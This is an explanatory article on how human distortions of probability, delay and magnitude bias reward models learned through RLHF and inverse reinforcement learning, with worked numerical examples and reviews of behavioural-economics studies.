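# How human distortions of probability, delay and magnitude affect learned reward models

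## What does a reward model assume about the people it learns from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when the goal is hard to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each output a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. Developers want the score to capture the intended reward, meaning the value a person would assign after full consideration.

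People's choices can differ from what they would value on full consideration, and behavioural economists have measured some of the differences. People tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight (probability weighting). They discount a reward steeply over the first stretch of delay and only slowly after that (hyperbolic discounting), and they rate a harm to a hundred people as nearly as bad as a harm to ten thousand (scope insensitivity). Whether these habits bias a learned reward in a predictable direction depends on the fitting procedure's assumptions about how people choose.

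### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method and used it to train software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward to every moment of a clip and was fitted so that the clip with the higher total would usually be the one people had picked. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes rewarded actions more likely, then trained the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much predicted reward as possible. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the feedback on the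 rest.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step recipe for language models that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then show annotators a prompt with two or more answers, record which answer they judge better, and fit a reward model to these judgments. The reward model is usually the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

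Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary signal of which answer won. The size of a reward difference then depends on how consistently people choose one kind of answer over another.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between consistency and size is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests:

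P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow the difference between them. If r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. With β = 3 the chance is 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. Fitting runs the calculation backwards. If 73 people in 100 pick A, and β is 1, the rewards must differ by about 1.

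Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Neither does doubling all rewards and halving β. For this reason, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves β out of most of its analysis, and researchers usually set it to 1. Estimating β requires what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a calibration reward function, meaning some choices for which the true rewards are already known.

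The parameter β describes random error well enough. Tired or hurried annotators make mistakes, and they make more of them when two answers are close in quality. Christiano and colleagues found they also had to account for people slipping at a constant rate even when the right choice is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. But both methods can only pull the predicted choice towards 50-50, never past it. As long as β is zero or more, the formula gives the option with the higher reward at least half of the choices, so no such value of β will fit if most people pick the option with the lower reward.

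Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, make this point with a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the sure $100. If dollars are the reward, the formula fits these choices best with β set to zero, which treats people as choosing at random even though they clearly favor the sure $100.

The same team asked 30 people recruited online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and cost them a different fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better bet, but more participants chose to stop. The sample was small and the scenario was hypothetical, but the preference for stopping held with and without time pressure, and whether or not participants knew the odds.

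*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection for language models. A fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise, but the paper lists several that are not, including hyperbolic discounting, scope insensitivity and a stronger response to losses than to gains.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, reports that a formula with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that fitting β improves the inferred reward. Setting β too high was particularly harmful. These results are compatible with Kwon's. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each choice, which limits the damage when the choices are misleading, but it carries no information about which way they mislead.

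In the $100 example, Kwon and colleagues took the dollar amounts as the rewards. A reward learner has to infer the rewards, so it can also explain the choices by concluding that $130 is worth less than 1.25 times as much as $100, which would make taking the sure money correct. Sometimes that conclusion is right, since an extra $30 may well matter less than the first $30. But if people took the sure money because they gave too much weight to the 20% chance of getting nothing, the learner has mistaken an error about probability for a fact about how much they value money.

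### Behaviour, risk and delay

Comparisons are one source of evidence about rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning uses another: it infers a reward function from what people do, by assuming how behaviour follows from reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula covers both:

P(choosing c) ∝ exp(β · E[r | c])

In a comparison, c is one of the two options offered. In a demonstration, c is one of the paths the person could have taken, so someone who steers a robot around a rug gives evidence that crossing the rug has a low reward. With two options and no uncertainty, the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model.

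The E in the formula stands for an average over what might happen, and it brings in a theory of choice under risk. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The theory lets the value u take any shape, so a person for whom extra money matters less and less can turn down the 80% gamble without violating it. But the theory does rule out treating a probability of 1% as if it were 5%.

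For time, the standard assumption in reinforcement learning is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay t by a constant factor γ once for every step of the wait:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 per year, a reward one year away keeps 90% of its value and a reward ten years away keeps 35%. Each further year reduces the value by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way and prefers the larger, later of two rewards will still prefer it as both draw near, whereas a hyperbolic discounter often switches to the smaller, earlier one. Christiano and colleagues did not discount within a clip, and they say in a footnote that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen. That assumption is harmless over two seconds but would be a strong one for a plan that runs for years.

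### Where a distortion ends up

If people break these assumptions, the effect on the learned reward depends on what the reward applies to. A response-level score, like those from an InstructGPT-style reward model, applies to a whole text or plan as described, including any probabilities and delays it mentions. An outcome-level reward, like Christiano's reward for each moment of play, applies to a single outcome or state, and a planner (an algorithm that works out which actions lead to the best results) combines these rewards using probabilities and time.

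In an invented example, a plan has a sure benefit worth 10 and a stated 1% chance of an accident worth −100, so its intended value is 10 − 1 = 9. A safe alternative is worth 7. On full consideration people should prefer the risky plan, and with β = 1 the formula predicts that 88% of them would. But if people treat the 1% as if it were 5%, the plan is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to them, and the formula predicts that only 12% would choose it.

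A response-level reward model fitted to these choices scores the risky plan 2 points below the safe one. That gap is wrong under the intended reward, but it matches how the annotators would judge the plans. Because the score includes their distortion, a policy trained on it will be about as cautious as the annotators were.

An outcome-level learner must fit the same choices while assuming that people multiply by the true 1%. Suppose it has already learned the correct values of the benefit (10) and the safe plan (7) from other comparisons. For the risky plan to come to 5, the accident must be worth −500, since 1% of −500 is −5. The planner then values this plan as the annotators do, but it goes wrong when the accident has a different probability. Suppose a second plan has a benefit of 40 and a 20% chance of the same accident, and people treat 20% as 25%.

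| | Plan with 1% risk | Plan with 20% risk | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Value people act on | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Response-level score | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Planner using outcome-level rewards | 5 | −60 | 7 |

The planner rejects the second plan by a wide margin, although the annotators would have correctly chosen it. The annotators' distortion belonged to small probabilities, but once it is built into the value of the accident, it applies at every probability. The size of the error in that value depends on the data. Comparisons at 20% alone would have given −125, and a mixture of the two would have given a value in between. The response-level column also assumes that annotators compared plans of both kinds. It is harder to say how a neural network would score a kind of plan missing from its data.

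Delay causes the same kind of error when the learner underestimates how much people discount future benefits. Suppose a benefit worth 10 arrives in a year, people treat it as worth 6, and the learner assumes that a year's wait reduces its value by 5%. The learner will then record the benefit as worth 6/0.95, or about 6.3. A planner using the learned rewards will value the benefit at 6.3 even when it is available today.

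Both cases need annotators who see the odds or the delay before they choose. If they instead watch a clip of what happened, they have no stated probability to misjudge. But Knox and colleagues point out that a model that sums the rewards in a clip can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins.

### Language-model training in 2025 and 2026

Current practice is mostly response-level. Lambert describes the standard set-up as one prompt, one answer and one score for the whole answer, usually with γ = 1, meaning no discounting. A plan and its stated risks are then scored as text, and nothing in the training procedure multiplies the value of an accident by its probability. By the reasoning above, such systems should by default copy annotators' distortions at roughly full strength without enlarging them. This inference is weaker where developers treat a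 conversation or a long task as a sequence of steps, each with its own reward.

Human comparisons are also no longer the only training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek R1 made popular in early 2025, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, then returns a reward of 1 or 0. This step doesn't use a model of human choice.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trains models this way on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted sum of the marks is the reward for the whole response. A distortion could enter the reward through the judge, which may have learned from human feedback, or through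 the weights on the criteria.

Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. Developers still buy human data, but the mix of human and AI data behind the latest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Human data have little bias only if annotators' mistakes mostly cancel out, which they don't if everyone overweights the same 1% risk.

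## How does the overweighting of rare outcomes shift a learned reward?

If people treat a 1% risk of an accident as 5%, an outcome-level learner that assumes expected utility can record the accident as five times worse than it is. The size of the error depends on how people respond to stated probabilities, which economists and psychologists have measured for decades, mostly with gambles for money. They summarise the results in a probability weighting function w(p), which gives the weight a stated probability p receives in a person's choices. For someone who follows expected utility, w(p) = p.

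### The shape of the curve

AI researchers often take their numbers from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), for which Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. On each trial a computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did the same with a second, more closely spaced list to narrow down the sum at which they would switch. Each student did this for 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses.

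To describe the answers, Tversky and Kahneman used this formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the curve is a straight line and people weight probabilities correctly. Lower values bend it more. The median student had γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain then has a weight of 0.055 and a 1% chance of a loss has 0.040, so treating 1% as 5% is a realistic error. At higher probabilities, people give outcomes too little weight. For losses, this starts at about 38%. A 50% chance of a loss counts as 45%, and a 90% chance as 77%.

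The curve predicts that people will seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four attitudes. For losses, 80% of choices were risk averse when the probability was 10% or less, and 87% were risk seeking when it was 50% or more.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another formula from assumptions about how people choose:

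w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

The two curves look similar over most of the range. Prelec's always crosses the straight line at 1/e, or about 37%, and it rises much more steeply near zero. With α = 0.65, a value Prelec uses for illustration, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.067.

Applying either formula to each outcome separately causes trouble when a plan has many possible outcomes. Suppose a plan can end in 50 slightly different losses, each with a 2% chance. The loss curve gives each of them a weight of 0.062, and together they would weigh 3.1, as if the plan could go wrong three times over. Cumulative prospect theory, the model that Tversky and Kahneman proposed, avoids this by ranking the outcomes first. (It also includes a curved value function that is steeper for losses than for gains.) With losses ordered from the worst upwards, the decision weights are:

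π₁ = w(p₁), π₂ = w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), π₃ = w(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − w(p₁ + p₂), …

Losses are ranked starting from the worst, and each outcome's weight is the amount it adds to the weight of "something at least this bad". The weights therefore sum to 1 for a plan with only losses. For gains, the ranking starts from the best outcome.

The weight of a rare outcome depends heavily on its rank. A loss with a 1% probability has a weight of 0.040 if it is the worst possible outcome. A slightly milder loss with the same probability, ranked just behind it, has a weight of 0.023. If a 1% loss ranks behind a 50% chance of something worse, its weight is only 0.006, which is less than its probability. Under the theory, people therefore overweight rare outcomes at the extremes and can underweight those in the middle.

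### What the learner infers

Suppose annotators compare plans that carry a risk p of some harm with plans that don't. Let H be the harm's intended size, and assume that its felt size is proportional to H. The annotators act as though the risk costs w(p)H. A learner that assumes expected utility thinks they are multiplying by p, so it looks for a size Ĥ that makes its own calculation agree with their choices:

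pĤ = w(p)H, and therefore Ĥ = H · w(p)/p

The learner's estimate of a harm is the harm's true size multiplied by w(p)/p, where p is the harm's probability and w(p) is the weight people give that probability. This factor is exact when the harm is the plan's worst outcome, every comparison uses the same p, and other data have already fixed the remaining rewards. The same factor applies to a gain if it is the plan's best outcome.

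Suppose a harm has a size of 100 and a probability of 1% in every comparison. With the 1992 loss parameter, w(0.01) is about 0.0397, so the annotators act as if the expected loss were 3.97, and the learner infers that the harm is 397. A planner that uses this reward will weigh the risk as the annotators do when the probability is 1%. But if the same harm later has a 50% chance, the planner will calculate an expected loss of 198. The annotators would treat that risk as a loss of about 45, and the intended value is 50.

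The table repeats the calculation for comparisons at other probabilities.

| Probability in the comparisons | Weight in people's choices | Learned size of a harm of 100 | Cost the planner assigns to a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 397 | 198 |
| 5% | 0.111 | 223 | 111 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 170 | 85 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 91 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.775 | 86 | 43 |

Comparisons that only use a 50% chance of harm make the harm look slightly too small, so whether the learned reward overstates or understates a harm depends on the probabilities developers ask about. Asking about unlikely harms can quadruple their estimated size, a much larger error than the 10 or 15% reduction from asking about likely ones.

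The same error occurs with gains, and it is larger because the probability-weighting curve bends more for gains than for losses. If annotators only ever see a benefit of 100 as a 1% chance, the learner values it at about 550. A planner will then put too much effort into obtaining that benefit once it becomes likely.

One of Prelec's examples shows that the problem extends beyond tiny probabilities. A person is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a coin toss for $30,000, and also between a coin toss for $10,000 and a one-in-six chance of $30,000. Under expected utility, the first answer means that $30,000 is worth twice as much as $10,000, and the second means that it is worth three times as much. No values for the two sums fit both answers, so a learner that assumes expected utility will infer one ratio or the other, or a compromise between them, depending on the questions used.

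The compromise is not an even one. When two plans are close in value, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is roughly the same as minimising squared errors in the differences between them. With comparisons at several probabilities, this gives:

Ĥ ≈ H · Σ p·w(p) / Σ p²

Each comparison influences the estimate in proportion to p², because changing the size of a harm barely changes the value of a plan in which the harm is unlikely. A comparison at 50% has 2,500 times the influence of one at 1%. With equal numbers of each, the learned size is 91, the same as it would be without the comparisons at 1%. The learner then predicts that people will largely ignore a 1% risk, and when they don't, it can only attribute their caution to noise.

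On this reasoning, a learned reward badly exaggerates a harm only if the harm appears in the data almost exclusively as a remote possibility. This is realistic for the worst harms, because the informative questions about them involve small risks, which people overweight. Asking annotators whether they would accept a 50% chance of a fatal accident to save a minute reveals little, since almost everyone would refuse however bad they think the accident is.

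This inflation does not arise when a reward model scores each response as a whole, because the model does not assign the harm a separate value that it could reuse at other probabilities.

### How firm the numbers are

Twenty-five students are a small sample for estimating a correction factor, but later work has confirmed the general shape of the curve. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, ran paid experiments with 2,939 students in 30 countries. They used a version of Prelec's formula with a second parameter that moves the crossing point. The parameter that bends the curve, which is again 1 when people use probabilities correctly, was 0.602 for gains and 0.641 for losses. For gains, it was below 0.9 in every country.

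Results for losses were less consistent. Students in Guatemala weighted probabilities almost correctly, while those in Cambodia and Nigeria hardly distinguished between moderate probabilities. This complicates reward learning, because accidents and other harms are losses.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. They use a curve that works on odds:

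w/(1 − w) = δ · (p/(1 − p))^γ

Here γ is sensitivity to probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The average sensitivity was 0.68, with a 95% credible interval of 0.66 to 0.70, and δ was 0.98. With these values, odds of 1 to 99 count as about 1 to 23, so a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.041, close to the 1992 figure for losses. The meta-analysis also gives a 99.2% probability that a future study will find a sensitivity below 1, so the direction of the distortion is about as well established as any finding in this field.

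The size in any particular setting is much less certain. Imai and colleagues recorded each study's location, participants, method of asking questions and many other features, which together explained only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity. The method of asking was the best predictor. Studies that used lists of sure amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman did, found a sensitivity 0.17 lower than studies that offered two options at a time.

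In *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider gave people the same choices both in lists and as separate pairs of options, and found the fourfold pattern clearly in the lists. Imai and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that the format causes part of the difference. Reward models learn mostly from comparisons of two options, so the usual parameters probably overstate the distortion in their data.

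Other features of annotation work have the opposite effect and lower sensitivity. Sensitivity was 0.11 lower in studies with hypothetical money than in those with real money, and 0.15 lower when the outcomes were things like health or time. Annotators rarely live with the consequences of the plan they prefer, and many of the consequences they read about aren't financial. These are correlations across studies, so it would be rash to add them up. But w(p)/p depends strongly on sensitivity. At a probability of 1%, it is 4.1 with the average sensitivity of 0.68, 2.4 with 0.80, and 7.0 with 0.56.

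Hardly anyone has tested very small probabilities. The lowest probability L'Haridon and Vieider tested was one in eight. Tversky and Kahneman included 1%, but they claim accuracy for their formula only between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The next table extends the three fitted curves into this range, where they differ only because of the choice of formula.

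| Factor w(p)/p for a loss with a probability of | 25 students, 1992 | 30 countries, 2019 | Meta-analysis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1 in a million | 72 | 6,300 | 82 |

The three curves are similar where data are plentiful, but at a probability of one in a million they differ by a factor of nearly 90. If people ignore such a risk completely, its true weight is zero. A learner could therefore make a catastrophic outcome look thousands of times worse than people think it is, or make it look unimportant, and developers can't tell from the existing experiments which to expect.

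The raw answers from 1992 help check the figure for 1% because they don't depend on a formula. If felt value is proportional to money, w(p)/p is the sure loss that a person finds as bad as the gamble, divided by the gamble's expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the median student's sure loss was $14, or 3.5 times the expected $4. For a 1% chance of losing $200, it was $3, or 1.5 times the expected $2. Both ratios are below the fitted curve's 4.0, partly because Tversky and Kahneman also fitted a curved value function, which accounts for some of the pattern. A fourfold inflation at 1% is best read as a round number from the middle of a wide range.

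### Annotators who watch instead of read

All of these estimates come from people who were told the odds. People who learn the odds by sampling, such as by pressing a button repeatedly and seeing what it pays, tend to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warrants. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues drew attention to this description-experience gap in 2004, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled the later studies in a 2018 meta-analysis. Imai and colleagues excluded such studies from their own data but note that many of them find a weighting curve with the reverse shape.

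Part of the explanation is that someone who watches 20 runs of a robot that crashes 1% of the time has an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

An invented example shows how this can affect a learned reward. Suppose a fast robot is worth 2 more than a slow one as long as it doesn't crash. It crashes in 1% of runs, and the penalty for a crash is 300. The expected penalty is 3 per run, so the slow robot is better by 1. Each annotator watches 20 runs of the fast robot and judges it by the average of what they saw, without distortion. The 82% who see no crash mostly choose the fast robot, and nearly all the others choose the slow one. About 72% of all annotators choose the fast robot. A learner that assumes every annotator knew the true crash rate will estimate the crash penalty at about 105, roughly a third of the correct figure.

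Information is lost because a single choice can't show how bad a crash was. An annotator who sees a crash rejects the fast robot, and would have done the same if the crash had been ten times worse. The bias largely disappears when the crash is milder. If the true penalty is 100, the learner infers about 101. The learner can also avoid the error by using the runs each annotator watched instead of the robot's true crash rate, if someone kept a record of those runs.

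The direction of the error should therefore depend on how annotators learn about a risk. If they read that a plan has a 1% chance of failing, an outcome-level learner should exaggerate how bad the failure is. The learner should understate it if annotators judge a system after watching it for a while, at least when the failure is severe. Neither error applies to short clips like those Christiano and colleagues used, but such clips hardly ever show a crash.

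Language-model annotators mostly read about outcomes instead of experiencing them, so their judgments are closer to decisions from description than to decisions from experience. But an answer that calls a side effect "rare" gives them no number to distort, and estimates from gambles with stated odds may not apply to such wording.

Imai and colleagues report a 2024 result by Oprea and Vieider that suggests the two modes can be combined. When people received a full description of a gamble and also saw samples drawn from it, their insensitivity to probability disappeared, even though the samples added no new information. This fits the view that the weighting comes partly from difficulty in taking in the numbers. If the result holds for annotators, rewards learned from people who both read the odds and see sampled outcomes should have little error in either direction.

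### A simulated test with a robot

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested what happens when a learner assumes expected utility but its teacher follows cumulative prospect theory. They used a two-dimensional simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene the robot can take one of seven actions, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left. Pedestrians don't always react the same way, so the team simulated every action 50 times per scene and treated the results as the action's possible outcomes.

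Five features describe each outcome: how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how far it made pedestrians deviate from their path, how much progress it made, how smoothly it moved and how many collisions it had. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the largest positive weight on progress (0.30) and the largest negative weight on collisions (−0.25).

The teachers were programs that compared pairs of actions and chose between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. One teacher followed expected utility. Another used the 1992 parameters, including a loss aversion of 2.25, so a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A third, called "Strong", had a loss aversion of 3 and a more sharply bent weighting curve, with both parameters at 0.50.

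Two learners then fitted rewards to the comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the weights on the five features. The other also estimated the parameters of prospect theory. In scenes outside the training data, the team scored both by regret, the difference in value between the action the teacher's own model would choose and the action the learned model chose. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

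With either of the risk-sensitive teachers, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better than the expected-utility learner. Its regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the other learner's regret stayed higher because it had the wrong model of its teacher. With the expected-utility teacher, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret, because the prospect-theory learner used some of its data to estimate extra parameters it didn't need. A developer who isn't sure that annotators distort probabilities therefore takes a risk with either learner.

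Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner explained the risk-sensitive choices by distorting the reward. The w(p)/p calculation makes this plausible, and implies that the learner would exaggerate the penalty for collisions where these are rare. But the paper reports regret, not the learned weights, and regret can't show whether the weights were distorted. It is measured against the action that the risk-sensitive teacher would pick. A learner with exactly the right weights on all five features would still show regret if it combined them by expected utility, because it would sometimes accept a small risk of collision that the teacher would refuse.

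The teachers also depart from expected utility through loss aversion and a curved value function, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overweighting rare events.

The size of that effect also differs somewhat from what the 1992 label suggests, because the team put the values 0.61 and 0.69 into Prelec's formula, although Tversky and Kahneman had estimated them for their own formula. With 50 equally likely outcomes, a collision that happens in one simulation has a probability of 2%. If it is the worst outcome and counts as a loss, the 1992 curve gives it a weight of 0.062. Prelec's formula with the same parameter gives it 0.077, and the "Strong" teacher gives it 0.138, almost seven times its probability.

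The prospect-theory learner learns the teacher's attitude to risk along with the reward, so a robot that acts on the fitted model will weight collisions as its teacher does. Others had already built systems that act this way when given the curve. For example, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, trained agents to reach a target past obstacles while minimising a cost computed with prospect theory.

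Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a more general training method. They found that with weighted probabilities, the best policy may have to choose at random between actions, and may also have to track the reward collected so far. An ordinary expected-reward planner needs to do neither in a task with a fixed number of steps. They assume that the curve is known and leave inferring human preferences to future work.

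Such planners also need the right curve, because a loose summary of the theory can get the direction of a preference wrong. Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the theory by writing that people prefer a sure $500 to a 10% chance of $5,000, and prefer a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $500. The 1992 parameters imply the reverse in both cases, because they make the 10% chance of winning worth about $740 and the 10% chance of losing as bad as a sure loss of about $670. The theory predicts caution about gains and risk-taking about losses at moderate and high probabilities, but the opposite for rare outcomes.

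Tung and colleagues used simulated teachers in their experiment, which they describe as preliminary, and leave validation with human subjects to future work. The simulated teachers could take in all 50 outcomes of an action at once, whereas a person would need either a written summary of the risks or a few runs to watch. The description-experience gap suggests that people would give collisions too much weight after reading the summary and too little after watching the runs, so a study with real annotators could find a shift in either direction, depending on which they saw.

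## How does the discounting of delayed outcomes shift a learned reward?

An outcome-level learner that misjudges how steeply people discount delayed outcomes will learn the wrong reward, just as it does when it misjudges how they weigh probabilities. The direction and size of the error depend on how people weigh delays and how the learner assumes they do.

### How people weigh delays

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight

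D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 0.05 per day, a reward loses 26% of its value over the first week of delay. If the reward is already a year away, one more week costs only another 1.8%. Under exponential discounting, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes, the proportion lost depends only on the length of the extra wait.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce preference reversals. With a discount rate of k = 0.05 per day, a person prefers 100 today to 110 in a week. If both rewards are postponed by more than 50 days, the same person prefers the 110.

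Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the evidence in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and called hyperbolic discounting the best documented departure from the exponential model. In one study they describe, Richard Thaler (1981) asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Other researchers found that a hyperbola fits answers like these better than an exponential does. Experimenters have also observed preference reversals directly, in people and in pigeons.

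The exact shape of the discount curve is less certain. The median answers in Thaler's study don't fit a single hyperbola, since they imply a k of 0.011 per day at one month but only 0.0016 at ten years. When Frederick and colleagues compared discount rates across studies and left out those with horizons of a year or less, the rates no longer fell as the horizon grew. They also report an experiment in which Daniel Read asked people about a two-year interval and about each of the three eight-month intervals within it. People discounted about equally over each eight-month interval, and the three combined gave more discounting than the two-year interval did. People may therefore be responding to the length of the interval they are asked about rather than its distance from the present. Most reversal studies also ask both questions at one sitting, so they show inconsistent preferences at a single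 moment, and it is only an inference that people would change their minds as the date approached.

Economists often use a simpler curve, quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u(x₀) + b(δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …)

Here everything after the present loses value once by the factor b (economists usually write β) and exponentially by the factor δ. A b below 1 is called present bias.

For money, b is closer to 1 than people often assume. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles. In the experiments, people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date and earned interest for waiting. The average b was about 0.95. It was 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort, such as tedious tasks. The paper also found signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias. Correcting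 for this gave values close to 1 for money and 0.90 to 0.93 for effort. The effort figures are probably the better guide to present bias, because people can receive money on one date and spend it on another.

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey, with 13,629 participants in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the later sum then rose or fell depending on their answer. To test for present bias, the survey also delayed both dates by a year. It tested for four other anomalies, and 54% of participants showed at least one of the five. All five appeared in every country, and differences were far larger within countries than between them. The most common anomaly, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in 40.1% of participants, so most people did not show present bias on this test. The choices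 were hypothetical, which makes them a fair match for annotation work.

### What the learner records

Let D(t) be the weight people give to a delay t, and d(t) the weight the learner assumes they give. A benefit worth R on arrival feels like D(t)R. The learner looks for a value R̂ that makes its own calculation agree, so d(t)R̂ = D(t)R, and therefore:

R̂ = R · D(t)/d(t)

This is the counterpart of w(p)/p for probabilities. It is exact under similar conditions, namely that every comparison uses the same delay and other data have already fixed the remaining rewards. The learner undervalues a delayed benefit if people discount more than it assumes, and overvalues it if they discount less.

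Suppose that on full consideration a benefit is worth 100 whenever it arrives, and that annotators discount hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per day. They value the benefit at 40 if it is due in 30 days, so a learner that assumes no discounting records 40.

A learner that assumes some discounting still needs a rate. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the discount rate is a free parameter in inverse reinforcement learning, so developers must either assume a value or fit one. If they fit an exponential curve to choices about 30-day delays, for which they know the true rewards, the daily discount factor is 0.40^(1/30), or about 0.970. If they use one-year delays, it is 0.992. The table shows what each learner records for a benefit of 100, depending on the delay in its comparisons.

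| Delay in the comparisons | Felt value | No discounting assumed | 0.970 per day assumed | 0.992 per day assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 74 | 74 | 92 | 78 |
| 30 days | 40 | 40 | 100 | 51 |
| 90 days | 18 | 18 | 284 | 38 |
| 365 days | 5 | 5 | 361,000 | 100 |

With a discount factor of 0.970, the learner slightly undervalues benefits less than 30 days away and overvalues later ones. The undervaluation never exceeds about 10%, but the overvaluation grows without limit as the delay increases, because the exponential curve keeps falling at the same rate while the hyperbola flattens out. For a benefit one year away, the learned value is 3,600 times the correct one. A planner that applies the same factor will still treat the benefit sensibly when it is a year away, because the planner's excessive discounting cancels the inflated value. But if the benefit becomes available next week,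 the planner will give up almost anything to get it.

The figure of 3,600 comes from a steep curve and a long extrapolation, and real errors should be much smaller. Thaler's median answers imply that people weight money a month away at 75% and money a year away at 30%. A learner that fits the one-month answer and compounds it would expect a weight of 3.2% at a year, so it would overvalue the later benefit by a factor of about 9.5. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, compounding a 30-day fit in the same way gives an error factor of 1.8 if b is 0.95 and 3.2 if b is 0.90. In all three calculations, the learner overvalues the later benefit. A learner that knew δ but ignored b would make an even smaller error, recording a benefit of 100 as 95 or 90 at any delay.

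Present bias may also have no effect on which of two plans a person prefers. This happens when all the consequences of both plans are in the future, because b multiplies them all equally. The plans then only seem closer in value, which makes choices less consistent, and a reward learner would fit a lower rationality parameter. On the quasi-hyperbolic account, annotators who read about plans that begin next month should therefore introduce no directional error through b. That error arises only when a choice involves both immediate and delayed consequences, such as an unpleasant task today for a benefit later.

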